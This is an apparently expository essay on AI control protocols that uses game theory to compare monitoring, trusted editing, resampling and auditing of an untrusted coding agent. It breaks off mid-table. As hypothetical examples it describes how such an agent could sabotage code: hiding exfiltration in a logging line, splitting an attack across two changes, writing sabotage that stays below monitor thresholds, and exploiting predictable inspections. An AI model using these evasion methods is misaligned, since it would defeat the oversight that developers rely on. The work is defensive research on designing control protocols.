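# Comparing AI control protocols within one common game

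## The four kinds of protocol and the game theory needed to compare them

An AI control protocol is a procedure for getting useful work from an AI model that may be trying to cause harm. Developers want to use this *untrusted model* because it is capable, but they cannot rule out that it would sabotage the work given a good opportunity. They usually also have a *trusted model*, generally weaker, which they assume is not working against them, and a limited amount of human attention. A protocol is a fixed rule for using all three together. The four main families are monitoring, trusted editing, resampling and auditing. Researchers usually test each family in its own setup, so it is hard to say which works best, or even to define "best" across experiments.

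### Why use an untrusted model at all

Developers call a capable model untrusted mostly because nobody knows how to certify it as trustworthy. A model is *misaligned* when its goals, and therefore its actions, depart from what its developers or users intended. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) calls misalignment an open scientific problem whose solutions are still at an early stage. "Untrusted" therefore describes what the developer knows about the model, and a well-meaning model can be untrusted.

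Developers' own estimates of the danger are low. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. A company has reasons to be generous when it grades its own models, though Bowman and colleagues published an independent review by the evaluator METR alongside their report. In a 2026 risk report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again argued that the risk was not significant, but it still monitors the model's work. The same report has sections on automatic monitoring of the model's coding sessions and on monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for approval.

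The checking matters more because these models work inside the companies that develop them. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months, and Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the model weights themselves (the numbers that make up a trained model), and outsiders see little of what they do. Some are never released. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic intends for internal use only. California and New York now require developers to explain how they manage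 the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

Pistillo and colleagues compare such a model to an employee with a security clearance. An agency gives its staff access to secrets because their jobs need it, but keeps vetting them and logging what they do, since some insiders have hidden their betrayals for decades. The comparison is good up to a point, but a model, unlike an employee, can attempt the same task again from an identical starting position with no memory of the first attempt. One of the four families of protocols depends on this ability.

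Pistillo and colleagues also caution that misbehaviour in adversarial tests does not mean a model will misbehave once deployed. Designers of control protocols can leave that question open, because they assume the model intends harm and try to find out how much harm would get past the protocol.

### Control among the other safeguards

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It divides technical safety work into four areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after they are built, and preparing society for failures. It uses "control" in the engineering sense of regulating a running system so that it behaves as wanted despite disturbances. Much of this work is routine, such as filtering a chatbot's replies. The harder part is overseeing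 "untrusted smarter systems" with a combination of humans and weaker but more trustworthy systems, which is what the four families of protocol attempt. Casper and Mindermann note that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing AI systems either. The "trusted" in "trusted model" is therefore an assumption, and a protocol that relies on it may fail if it is wrong.

Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about AI misbehaviour into means, motive and opportunity, and they put monitoring and tests of control measures under opportunity. This fits what a protocol does, since it restricts what the model can accomplish without changing its abilities or goals.

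Control is also only one layer of defence among several. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth" that combines interventions during training, safeguards at deployment, monitoring after deployment, and the resilience of society at large. It illustrates these layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where a threat that gets through a hole in one slice may hit the next.

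The picture of layered defenses fits accidents better than it fits an opponent. If two filters each miss one harmful output in ten and their misses are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. But an attacker who knows what both filters miss will send exactly that, so the one-in-a-hundred estimate no longer holds. Bengio and colleagues themselves report that attacks designed to break each layer in turn can defeat several layers at once. Casper and Mindermann mention efforts to quantify the joint success probability of combined control strategies. Any such estimate requires a model of how the attacker chooses, which game theory provides.

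### Red team, blue team

The two players, the red team and the blue team, take their names from computer security. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines a red team as a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attacks and a blue team as the group that defends. A neutral white team helps set and enforce the rules of the exercise.

In AI control, the blue team designs the protocol, and the red team chooses how the untrusted model behaves, aiming to cause harm. The red team stands in for a hostile model that may not exist. It tries to behave as badly as such a model could, so that the blue team learns about the worst case before meeting it. Someone also has to set the rules, as a white team does, by deciding what each side may know, which tasks the model gets, and what counts as harm. These decisions shape the result before either team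 acts.

### The four families

Suppose a company asks an untrusted model for a script that backs up customer records every night. An honest script only makes the backup, while a sabotaged one also copies the records to an outside address, in a line that looks like routine logging.

Under *monitoring*, a scorer, often the trusted model, gives every script a number for how suspicious it looks. High scores trigger an action. Bengio and colleagues list the usual ones as logging the event, filtering or modifying the content, setting off a failsafe, and handing the decision to a human. Low-scoring scripts run as written, so the drawbacks are the extra computation on every script and the delay to honest scripts that trigger false alarms.

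In *trusted editing*, the trusted model rewrites the script instead of giving a verdict on it. The rewrite keeps what seems necessary for the backup, and the company runs only the rewritten version. This may remove the odd logging line even if no one recognised it as an attack, but it may also remove clever, legitimate code that the weaker trusted model could not interpret. This loss of quality is the main drawback.

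*Resampling* sends the same request to the untrusted model one or more extra times and uses all the answers to decide which script to accept, if any. If one script in five contacts an outside address and the other four do not, the blue team has a reason to reject that one. Each sample adds to the computing bill, and comparing the samples won't reveal a flaw that the model puts in all five.

*Auditing* uses the scarce time of reliable reviewers, who are usually people. The protocol selects a share of the scripts, at random or by some rule, and the reviewers stop any harmful ones they find there. The rest go through unread. Auditing takes expert hours and causes delay. It is also somewhat idealised to assume that the reviewers are reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who oversee AI systems tend to trust them more than they should,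 a habit known as automation bias, and that some decisions happen too fast for a human to take part.

The families are easy to combine. For example, a protocol can use suspicion scores to choose which scripts the auditors read, or have an editor work on only the scripts that a monitor has flagged. All of them give up some *usefulness*, the share of the untrusted model's honest work that survives the protocol, in exchange for safety. A protocol that discards every script is perfectly safe but has zero usefulness.

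Suppose, with invented numbers, that one laboratory's monitoring protocol stopped 90 of 100 sabotaged scripts, while another's trusted editing protocol stopped 70 of 100. Monitoring may be the better protocol, but the second laboratory may equally have had a more inventive red team, tasks in which sabotage is easier to hide, or a weaker trusted model. Both the protocols and the setups contribute to the 20-point gap, and we cannot separate the two effects from the percentages alone. Bengio and colleagues, writing in 2025 about AI safeguards in general, complained of a shortage of shared metrics and evaluation methods. If all four families were strategies in one game, researchers could at least keep the setup fixed and change only the protocol.

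### Two doors

A building with two doors is enough to introduce the game theory. The blue team has one guard, and the red team picks a door to break in through without seeing where the guard is standing. If the door is guarded, the break-in fails and the blue team loses nothing. If it is unguarded, the blue team loses 10 at door 1, where the valuables are, and 5 at door 2.

| Blue team's loss | Red attacks door 1 | Red attacks door 2 |
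|---|---|---|
| Blue guards door 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue guards door 2 | 10 | 0 |

A *strategy* is a player's rule for choosing an action, and a *payoff* is what a player gains or loses from a pair of choices. Each number in the table is both blue's loss and red's gain. A game in which one player's loss is always the other's gain is a *zero-sum game*.

If blue always guards door 1, red's *best response* is to attack door 2, and blue loses 5. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. If blue always guards door 2, red's best response is to attack door 1, and blue loses 10. So if blue always guards the same door, the smallest loss it can guarantee is 5.

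Blue can do better by being unpredictable. A *mixed strategy* picks among actions with fixed probabilities. Let blue guard door 1 with probability $p$ and door 2 otherwise. An attack on door 1 succeeds only when the guard is elsewhere, so its expected cost is $10(1-p)$. An attack on door 2 costs $5p$ on average. Raising $p$ makes the first attack less rewarding and the second more so, and red will pick whichever is larger, so blue wants the two to be equal:

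$$10(1-p) = 5p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

With the guard at door 1 two thirds of the time, the expected loss is 3.33 whichever door red attacks. The exact odds matter because being unpredictable in the everyday sense is not enough. If the guard chooses a door by tossing a fair coin each night, red attacks door 1 every time and the expected loss is 5, the same as if blue left the guard at door 1 permanently.

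Red can do the same calculation. If red attacks door 1 with probability $q$, its expected gain is $5(1-q)$ when blue guards door 1 and $10q$ when blue guards door 2. These are equal at $q = 1/3$, and the gain is again 3.33. Red's best strategy is therefore to attack the *less* valuable door two times out of three, because blue guards the more valuable one more often. Anyone who used a count of past attacks to decide which door most needs protecting would choose the wrong one.

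Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, open with what is really the same game. One player hides either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and the other picks a hand and keeps what is there. That game is worth two thirds of a coin to the player who picks, and with coins worth 5 each it becomes the two doors. Endriss (2024), in *Zero-Sum Games*, gives a general formula. For a table with $A$ and $B$ in the top row and $C$ and $D$ in the bottom row, equalising the payoffs leads to

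$$\frac{AD - BC}{A - B - C + D},$$

which for the doors is $-50/-15$, or 3.33. Before using it one should check that neither player already has a fixed action that mixing cannot improve on, since in that case the formula can give a wrong answer.

It is no accident that blue's calculation and red's arrive at the same number. Write $L(x,y)$ for blue's expected loss when blue plays the mixed strategy $x$ and red plays $y$. The *minimax theorem* holds that for every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many actions there is a single number $V$, the value of the game, with

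$$\min_x \max_y L(x,y) = V = \max_y \min_x L(x,y).$$

On the left blue commits first and red responds, and on the right red commits first. Without randomness, blue loses 5 at the two doors if it moves first and nothing if it moves second. With mixed strategies, the order makes no difference. According to the survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, Émile Borel suspected that some games might have no value even when the players can randomise, but John von Neumann proved the theorem in 1928.

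A blue team can therefore let the red team know the guard's odds without losing anything, provided the red team cannot see tonight's draw. Security agencies already work somewhat like this. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport and by the US Federal Air Marshals Service, planned with leader-follower games in which the attacker sees the defender's strategy before choosing a target. The paper proposes assigning scarce reviewers of AI systems in the same way.

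Karlin and Peres define a player's safety value as the best expected result the player can guarantee, over all of that player's strategies. The term is narrower for control protocols, where a protocol's *safety value* is the probability that no serious harm occurs when the red team plays its best strategy against that particular protocol. Ranking protocols by this probability instead of by expected cost can reverse their order. Suppose every successful break-in counts as serious harm, whichever door it happens at. The guard who spends two thirds of the time at door 1 leaves door 2 open two thirds of the time, so a red team that attacks door 2 succeeds that often and the safety value is one third. With harm defined this way, the coin-tossing guard is better, with a safety value of one half, even though the first guard has the lower expected cost (3.33 against 5).

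A weak red team distorts the comparison in a different way, because it can make the worse protocol look better. Suppose the testers only try door 1. A guard who always stands there loses nothing in the test, although a competent attacker would inflict a loss of 5. The two-thirds guard loses 3.33 in the test and would lose the same amount against any attacker.

A protocol's expected loss also depends on the building. If there are more valuables behind door 1, so that a break-in there means a loss of 20, a guard who chooses door 1 with probability two thirds risks an expected loss of 6.67. The best probability for this building is four fifths, which lowers the expected loss to 4. A laboratory that tried the two-thirds rule in both buildings would record 3.33 in the first and 6.67 in the second for the same protocol.

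The door example leaves out usefulness. Its guard never turns away an honest visitor, whereas each of the four families of protocol loses some honest work or uses extra resources to keep it. Once the blue team cares about that work as well as about harm, its interests are no longer the exact opposite of the red team's, so a single table of losses can't describe the game.

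## The common game written out

In the two-door example, the game ends after one move and each outcome has a single value. An AI model working in a company makes hundreds of moves, and its overseers see only part of what it does and want useful work as well as safety. Game theorists typically model such situations as a *partially observable stochastic game*, which has several rounds, involves chance, and includes players who may not see everything that matters. Researchers first modelled AI control as such a game in 2024.

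### A thousand changes, twenty inspections

The following example, with invented numbers, fills in every part of such a game. An untrusted coding agent submits 1,000 changes to a company's software, one after another, and people have time to inspect 20 of them. Inspectors always recognise sabotage in the changes they inspect, and if they find any, the company shuts the agent down permanently. A change goes live as soon as the company accepts it, and a single sabotaged change does serious, irreversible harm.

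The company could inspect 20 changes at random and accept the rest unread. It could accept only the 20 that people read and discard the other 980. Or it could have a trusted model score or rewrite every change. To compare these plans, the company has to write down what each side can see and do.

| Part of the game | In the example |
|---|---|
| States $S$, with a starting state | Everything that affects what can happen next: the code so far, the current task, the inspections left, whether sabotage has gone live |
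| Red's actions $A_R$ | Every text that the agent could submit as a change |
| Blue's actions $A_B$ | Accept, reject, score, rewrite, ask for another version, inspect |
| Observations $O_R$ and $O_B$ | Red sees the task and the code; blue sees the submitted text and any score, rewrite or verdict it has asked for |
| Transitions $P$ | The odds of each next state and each pair of observations, given the present state and both sides' actions |
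| Horizon $T$ | 1,000 changes |
| Harm score $h$ | 1 when a sabotaged change goes live, otherwise 0 |
| Work score $u$ | What an accepted change is worth to the company; 0 for a rejected or broken one |

Most of these parts come from the definition in Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity* (2007), which gives each player a single reward. The control game instead has separate scores for harm and for work, because a protocol can do well on one and badly on the other. Formally, both players act at every step. When only one has a real choice, as when the agent writes and the company waits, the other has a single dummy action.

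The trusted model scores and rewrites in a fixed way, with some randomness, so the game includes its behaviour in the transitions, along with the inspectors' verdicts, rather than treating the model as a player. This assumes that the trusted model is not working against its developers. If the assumption is wrong, red controls some of what the table lists as chance.

A *strategy* in a game with many rounds is a rule that takes everything a player has seen and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. A protocol is a strategy for blue, written $\pi$, and the untrusted model's behaviour is a strategy for red, written $\rho$. How much red can plan depends on what it remembers. If it keeps notes from one task to the next, it can wait for a good opportunity. If it starts each task afresh, it can't tell whether it is on the tenth change or the nine-hundredth unless it can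 infer this from the code.

When blue resamples, the model writes its second version with no memory of the first. The simplest way to represent this is to let red choose the probability of each possible text instead of a single text. Chance then draws as many versions as blue requests from those probabilities. Red can still sabotage one version in five on average, but it can't choose which ones.

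### Two scores, two opponents

In symbols, the safety value of a protocol is

$$\mathrm{Safe}(\pi)=\min_{\rho}\;\Pr\nolimits_{\pi,\rho}\big[h_1+h_2+\dots+h_T=0\big],$$

where $h_t$ is the harm score in round $t$. The minimum runs over every strategy that red could use, including those that no red team has thought of.

Random inspection has a safety value of 0.02. If the agent sabotages the first change, it fails only when that change is one of the 20 inspected, so it succeeds 98% of the time. Counting the inspections and waiting for a safe moment does not improve its chances. The 20 inspections are spread at random over the 1,000 changes, so whatever the agent has seen so far, the next change is exactly as likely to be inspected as the final one. Every rule for choosing when to sabotage therefore fails with the same probability as always sabotaging the final change, which is 0.02.

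The same 20 inspections can also give a safety value of 0. If the company inspects every fiftieth change, an agent that knows the rule sabotages the first change and always succeeds. Random inspection also gives 0 if the company lets the agent continue after catching it, because the agent can then sabotage all 1,000 changes and have only 20 of them caught. Two laboratories could therefore both report "random inspection of 2 percent" for games that differ in what happens after the agent is caught.

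Usefulness, the surviving share of honest work, is a ratio of two averages:

$$\mathrm{Use}(\pi)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\rho_0}\big[u_1+\dots+u_T\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0,\rho_0}\big[u_1+\dots+u_T\big]}.$$

Here $\rho_0$ is honest behaviour, $\pi_0$ is the protocol that accepts everything unchanged, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. Random inspection has a usefulness of 1, since honest changes pass. If all changes are worth the same, accepting only the 20 inspected ones gives a usefulness of 0.02 and a safety value of 1, which are the values for random inspection swapped.

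The two formulas use different opponents because one of the scores would be uninformative if both used the same one. Nearly every protocol is perfectly safe with an honest model, and every protocol is useless with a model that minimizes usefulness, since that model can submit a thousand blank files. The company doesn't know whether its model is honest, so it must run the same protocol either way. It therefore wants to know how much harm the protocol lets through if the model is malicious and how much work the protocol wastes if the model is honest.

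No single run of the agent yields both numbers, and nobody can be certain that they have observed $\rho_0$, because a hostile model may work honestly for months while it waits for its chance. This matters little for measuring usefulness if the model sabotages only one change in 1,000, since it delivers almost as much as an honest one. But if the model holds back effort throughout, the measured usefulness would be misleading, because the model's ordinary work would differ from what it would do if it were honest.

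### The four families as restrictions on blue

Blue's list of actions in the full game includes scoring, rewriting, asking again and inspecting. Each family of protocol uses only some of them.

| Family | What blue sees | What blue may do | What the family rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The submitted change and its suspicion score | Accept low scores; log, block or hand over high ones | Replacing the change with another text |
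| Trusted editing | The submitted change and the trusted model's rewrite | Accept the rewrite or reject the change | Accepting the original text |
| Resampling | Several versions of the same change | Accept one version or none | Altering any version |
| Auditing | The submitted change and, after an inspection, the truth about it | Inspect while inspections remain; accept or reject | Inspecting more than 20 changes |

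With the families in this form, a researcher can keep the states, red's options and both scores fixed and change only the row. A combined protocol draws on more than one row. If extra computation carries no penalty, the best protocol in the full game is at least as good as the best one in any row, because blue can always ignore the added actions.

That guarantee does not cover any particular combination. Suppose the company spends its 20 inspections on the changes with the highest suspicion scores. If the agent can write sabotage that always scores below the top 20, the safety value falls from 0.02 to 0, which is worse than inspecting 20 changes at random.

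### Who moves first

In the formula for the safety value, red chooses $\rho$ after blue has chosen $\pi$, so the control game is a leader-follower game. Such games are also called Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described the idea in 1934.

A protocol is a fixed rule that a company applies thousands of times, so the company shouldn't rely on keeping it secret. The model's training data may describe the protocol, or the model may work out the rule from which of its changes are returned. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) appeal to the computer security principle that an audit rule, like a cipher, should work even when everyone knows it. Kim and colleagues concede that an attacker rarely sees the whole rule, but they call assuming that it does a "conservative design principle", since a rule that still works after it leaks will probably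 work under milder conditions. Even if Red knows the rule, it cannot see the draw that decides whether the current change is inspected.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) addresses the objection. Some attackers strike without studying the defences, because doing so takes too many resources or the guards are in plain clothes. Each side then chooses without knowing the other's strategy. A defender who prepared for an informed attacker may therefore have chosen the wrong strategy, though this does not matter in a zero-sum game such as the two doors.

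A blue team that also values useful work is no longer red's exact opposite, but for choosing strategies it might as well be. Let blue maximise a weighted sum,

$$W(\pi,\rho)=w\,\Pr\nolimits_{\pi,\rho}[\text{no harm}]+(1-w)\,\mathrm{Use}(\pi),$$

with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Usefulness depends on blue's protocol and on honest behaviour, so nothing red does can change the second term. When red makes harm as likely as it can, it also makes $W$ as small as it can. The minimax theorem therefore applies to $W$, and the order of moves makes no difference to what blue can secure. This is a further reason to measure usefulness against an honest model.

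The equivalence no longer holds when red wants something besides harm. For example, an agent might gain 1 from successful sabotage and lose $c$ if the company catches it and shuts it down. Under random inspection, sabotage brings this agent $0.98-0.02c$ on average, which is negative once $c$ exceeds 49. Twenty inspections would then deter it completely, although the safety value is still 0.02 because it assumes an agent that cares only about harm. This deterrence depends on the company committing to the inspections. They cost money, so once the agent behaves, the company is tempted to stop, and an agent that expects this has a reason to resume the sabotage.

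Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game in which the gap is easy to compute. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader does better with a than with b whatever the follower does. If both move at once, the leader therefore plays a, the follower's best response is c, and the leader gets 1. This pair is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning each strategy is a best response to the other. But if the leader commits to tossing a fair coin between a and b, the follower expects 0.5 from either c or d. If the follower then chooses d, the leader gets 2.5 on average instead of 1.

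In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a general method for finding the best commitment. For each possible reply, it finds the leader's best odds among those that make this reply a best response, then picks the best of these results. In the game above, let $x$ be the probability of a. The follower is willing to play d when $1-x\ge x$, and the leader then gets $3x+2(1-x)=2+x$, which is largest at $x=\tfrac12$ and equals 2.5. The follower is willing to play c when $x\ge 1-x$, and the leader then gets $x$, which is at most 1. The best commitment is therefore $x=\tfrac12$, with the follower playing d. The calculation for each reply is a *linear program*, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large. Blocki and colleagues adapted the method to a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records and also decides how hard to punish offenders.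 Adding the punishment makes the constraints quadratic, so they compute an approximate answer, which can be as close to the best as desired.

A leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in a Nash equilibrium, which suggests that leading never hurts. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves a version of this for all finite games with mixed strategies. The result holds only if the follower sees the commitment. In the little game, a follower who expects simultaneous play chooses c, and a leader who tosses the coin gets 0.5, half of what it would have got without the coin toss.

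Another weakness of the coin toss is that it leaves the follower indifferent. The usual theory lets the follower break ties in the leader's favour, which is a generous assumption about an adversary. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume the reverse, that the people under audit choose the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. In one of their examples, an honest low claim pays 1 and a high claim pays 2, but a false high claim costs the claimant 4 if the auditor checks it. If the auditor checks with probability $p$, lying pays $2-4p$ on average, which equals the honest payment at $p=\tfrac14$. At exactly one quarter, the indifferent claimants all lie. Above one quarter they all tell the truth, and because checks cost money, the auditor wants $p$ to be as low as possible. There is no lowest number above one quarter, so no audit rule is best, because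 any rule that keeps claimants honest can be improved by moving $p$ closer to one quarter. The safety value doesn't depend on how red breaks ties, because all of red's best responses lead to the same probability of harm.

### Security games as a frame for AI oversight

The games behind the airport patrols belong to a well-studied class called *security games*. A defender has a few resources and many targets, and the attacker sees the odds that each target has cover, then picks one. If target $t$ has cover with probability $c_t$, the defender's expected payoff from an attack there is

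$$c_t\,U^{c}(t)+(1-c_t)\,U^{u}(t),$$

where $U^{c}(t)$ is the payoff with cover and $U^{u}(t)$ the payoff without it.

Kim and colleagues propose this class as a single framework for AI oversight, from training to deployment. During training, the attacker corrupts some of the human feedback that shapes a model, and the defender chooses which samples to recheck. In evaluation, the targets are fields such as coding and medicine, and the defender assigns reviewers according to how much damage a failure would do. In deployment, the defender decides which model should handle which task. The attacker may be a malicious user or bad luck, which the framework treats as if it always struck the weakest spot.

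The attackers they consider are mostly people, and they count it as an advantage that the framework need not attribute agency to the AI model. Control protocols are instead designed on the suspicion that the model itself may be the attacker. The mathematics is the same either way, because red is defined as whoever makes harm most likely.

Auditing fits the security game almost perfectly, with the 1,000 changes as the targets and the 20 inspections as the resources. Monitoring fits fairly well if the suspicion scores sort the changes into groups that get different amounts of cover. Trusted editing and resampling do not fit, because payoffs in the usual security game depend only on which target the attacker picks and whether it has cover. An editor's success depends on the text that red wrote, and a comparison of samples depends on how red's texts vary. The security game is better seen as a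 one-round special case of the larger game.

Korzhyk and colleagues found that in this special case the best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy for simultaneous play, provided that a guard who may cover a set of targets may also cover just part of it, as at Los Angeles airport. A defender in that position need not worry about what the attacker has seen. The result can fail if the attacker can hit several targets at once, and in their experiments it failed in a relatively large number of such games. A coding agent is this kind of attacker, because it can sabotage as many changes as it likes. The zero-sum argument still holds for a red team that cares only about harm, but an analyst who gives the agent any other motive can't rely on the airport result.

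Kim and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Setting the payoffs for feedback auditing requires estimating how much misalignment each corrupted sample causes, from noisy data and with annotators who may be colluding. In deployment, the risks of different models on different tasks are often unknown, and they change while the system runs. Human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and there is no common way to model them all as defensive resources. There are too few records of real attacks to learn much about how attackers choose. Because security games assume a very strong adversary, Kim and colleagues also want to know what guarantees hold against weaker ones.

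The problem with the payoffs seems the most serious. As in the example of the two doors, the best odds depend on the stakes, so a company that misjudges the stakes will choose the wrong protocol even if its calculations are correct. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments, so we don't yet know how much such errors would matter in practice.

### How hard the full game is to solve

Computer scientists have known since the early 2000s that games with hidden information can be extremely hard to solve. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) compares three situations without an opponent. If one decision-maker sees everything, a computer can find the best strategy in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. If that decision-maker sees only part of the situation, most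 researchers believe that the problem has no polynomial-time solution. If two cooperating decision-makers see different things, the problem is "NEXP-complete", which means that it provably has no polynomial-time solution.

Their proof is like questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The process shows each player one position on an enormous grid, and the player must name the tile that belongs there. Neither player knows which position the other has seen, and they avoid a penalty only if their answers always fit a single legal tiling. A winning pair of strategies therefore exists exactly when a legal tiling exists, and deciding whether a legal tiling exists is already known to be that hard.

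Blue is in this position if its trusted model and its inspectors see different things and cannot share them, even without an enemy. If they pool everything they see, they count as one player and this source of difficulty disappears. Goldsmith and Mundhenk added an enemy and showed that the problem moves up another complexity class for two competing teams of at least two members each. This is because, after guessing a good strategy for one team, one must also check that no strategy of the other team defeats it. They left open the case of one player against one.

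With one blue player and one red player, the difficulty is *nested beliefs*. Blue has to consider what red has done, what red believes blue suspects, and so on without end. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) avoids this regress by assuming that red sees everything except the move blue is about to make. Blue then only needs to track its own belief, which is the probability it gives to each state, such as the chance that sabotage has already gone live. In a zero-sum game, the guarantee of a strategy computed this way also holds against opponents who know less.

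Letting the red team see the whole state makes the analysis somewhat too cautious, and the modeller has to be careful about what the state includes. If the company draws its 20 positions in advance and the list is part of the state, the red team can read it, and the safety value drops from 0.02 to 0. The company can avoid this by making a fresh draw at each change, inspecting it with probability equal to the inspections left divided by the changes left. This keeps the odds the same without creating a list that the red team could read.

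Horák and colleagues solved games with as many as 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions. The coding example has about 42,000 states even if each state records only how many changes have come in, how many inspections remain and whether sabotage has gone live. More recent work on the general problem includes *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025), which deals with near-optimal solutions for two opposed players under partial observation. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, give algorithms and hardness results for commitments in games with several moves.

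All these hardness results concern the worst case, so particular games can still be easy to solve. Random inspection, for example, took only a few lines with the deck of cards and needed no algorithm. The full control game is infeasible to solve because red can write so many different things. A change of 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take more than $10^{2300}$ forms. No program can list all of red's actions, let alone its strategies.

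### Replacing texts with scores

Researchers therefore shrink the game. A natural way is to replace each text with a few numbers, such as its suspicion score and whether it is harmful, and to let red choose among those numbers. The smaller game is easy to solve, but its solution may be wrong for the original game.

Suppose two kinds of sabotage both get a suspicion score of 0.3. One is in a stray logging line, and the trusted editor removes it 90 percent of the time. The other is in the main calculation, and the editor removes it 10 percent of the time. In a game that records only scores, they count as a single action. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, editing appears to remove that action half the time, which gives a safety value of 0.5. But a red team that can choose its own text will pick the second kind, so the true value is 0.1.

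Merging texts takes options away from red, so for any given protocol it can only raise the computed safety value or leave it unchanged. It also prevents blue from telling the merged texts apart, which can only lower the best safety value blue can reach. Because these errors have opposite effects, the best safety value in the small game may be too high or too low, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

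Reducing each output to a suspicion score loses more information that matters for resampling than for monitoring. Five versions of the backup script may all score 0.1 even though only one contacts an outside address, a difference that is visible in the scripts but not in their scores. A model of resampling therefore needs at least one more number, for how much the versions differ, and the choice of that number determines which attacks the model can represent.

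The agent can also spread sabotage over time. It might add a harmless setting in change 212 and, in change 640, code that is dangerous only in combination with that setting. If harm is scored one change at a time, both changes score 0. Kim and colleagues mention a related difficulty, which is that many tasks for language models are built from parts, and it is unclear how to define a target for a weakness that lies in the combination. In the coding example, if an inspector recognises the sabotage only after reading both halves, random inspection catches it with probability $\frac{20\times19}{1000\times999}$, or about 0.04 percent, compared with 2 percent for sabotage contained in a single change.

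## Monitoring and auditing: catching harmful outputs with limited attention

A company that can read only 20 of 1,000 changes needs a way to choose which ones to read. In monitoring, the trusted model scores every change, and people read the 20 with the highest scores. How much this helps depends on how often the trusted model makes mistakes and the extent to which the untrusted model can cause those mistakes.

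### False alarms and misses

A monitor raises an alarm when a suspicion score passes a threshold. The *false-alarm rate*, written $\alpha$, is the share of honest changes that set off an alarm. The *detection rate*, written $1-\beta$, is the share of sabotaged changes that do, so $\beta$ is the share that the monitor misses. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The monitor's *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. If a monitor raised alarms at random, its curve would be a straight diagonal, because it would flag honest and sabotaged changes equally often.

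Suppose the monitor catches 60 percent of sabotaged changes at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, and one change in 1,000 is harmful. The 999 honest changes set off about 20 false alarms. The harmful one adds 0.6 of an alarm on average, so the chance that a given alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+19.98}\approx 0.03.$$

The monitor is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance that a change is harmful from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 34. Most alarms are false because honest changes are so common. If only one change in 100,000 were harmful, the same monitor would raise 2,000 false alarms for every harmful change, and only about 0.03 percent of its alarms would be correct.

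Moving the threshold changes all of these numbers together. The options below are for the same monitor, again with one harmful change in 1,000, and assume that the scores of honest and sabotaged changes follow two bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 1,000 changes | Detection rate | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 22% | 18% |
| 2% | 20 | 60% | 3% |
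| 10% | 100 | 85% | 0.8% |

The best row depends on what happens after an alarm. If the company blocks every flagged change, the 2 percent threshold gives a usefulness of 0.98. If people read the flagged changes instead, no honest work is lost, but 20 alarms use up the whole inspection budget. At the 10 percent threshold, the monitor flags the sabotage 85 percent of the time, but inspectors who pick 20 of the 100 alarms at random find it only 17 percent of the time.

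### The best test for a known pattern of sabotage

In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which test has the highest detection rate for a given false-alarm rate. Let $f_0(x)$ be the probability that an honest change looks like $x$, and $f_1(x)$ the probability that a sabotaged one does. Under the *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, no test with a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ detects more than the test that raises an alarm whenever

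$$\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}>k,$$

with $k$ chosen so that the false-alarm rate comes to exactly $\alpha$. If many changes have a ratio of exactly $k$, the test flags a random share of them.

Flagging everything that looks like $x$ adds $f_0(x)$ to the false alarm rate and $f_1(x)$ to the detection rate. The best plan is therefore to flag whatever gives the most detection per false alarm first, and continue until the false alarm rate reaches its limit. Suppose a monitor can distinguish only four kinds of change.

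| Kind of change | Share of honest changes | Share of sabotage in the test set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
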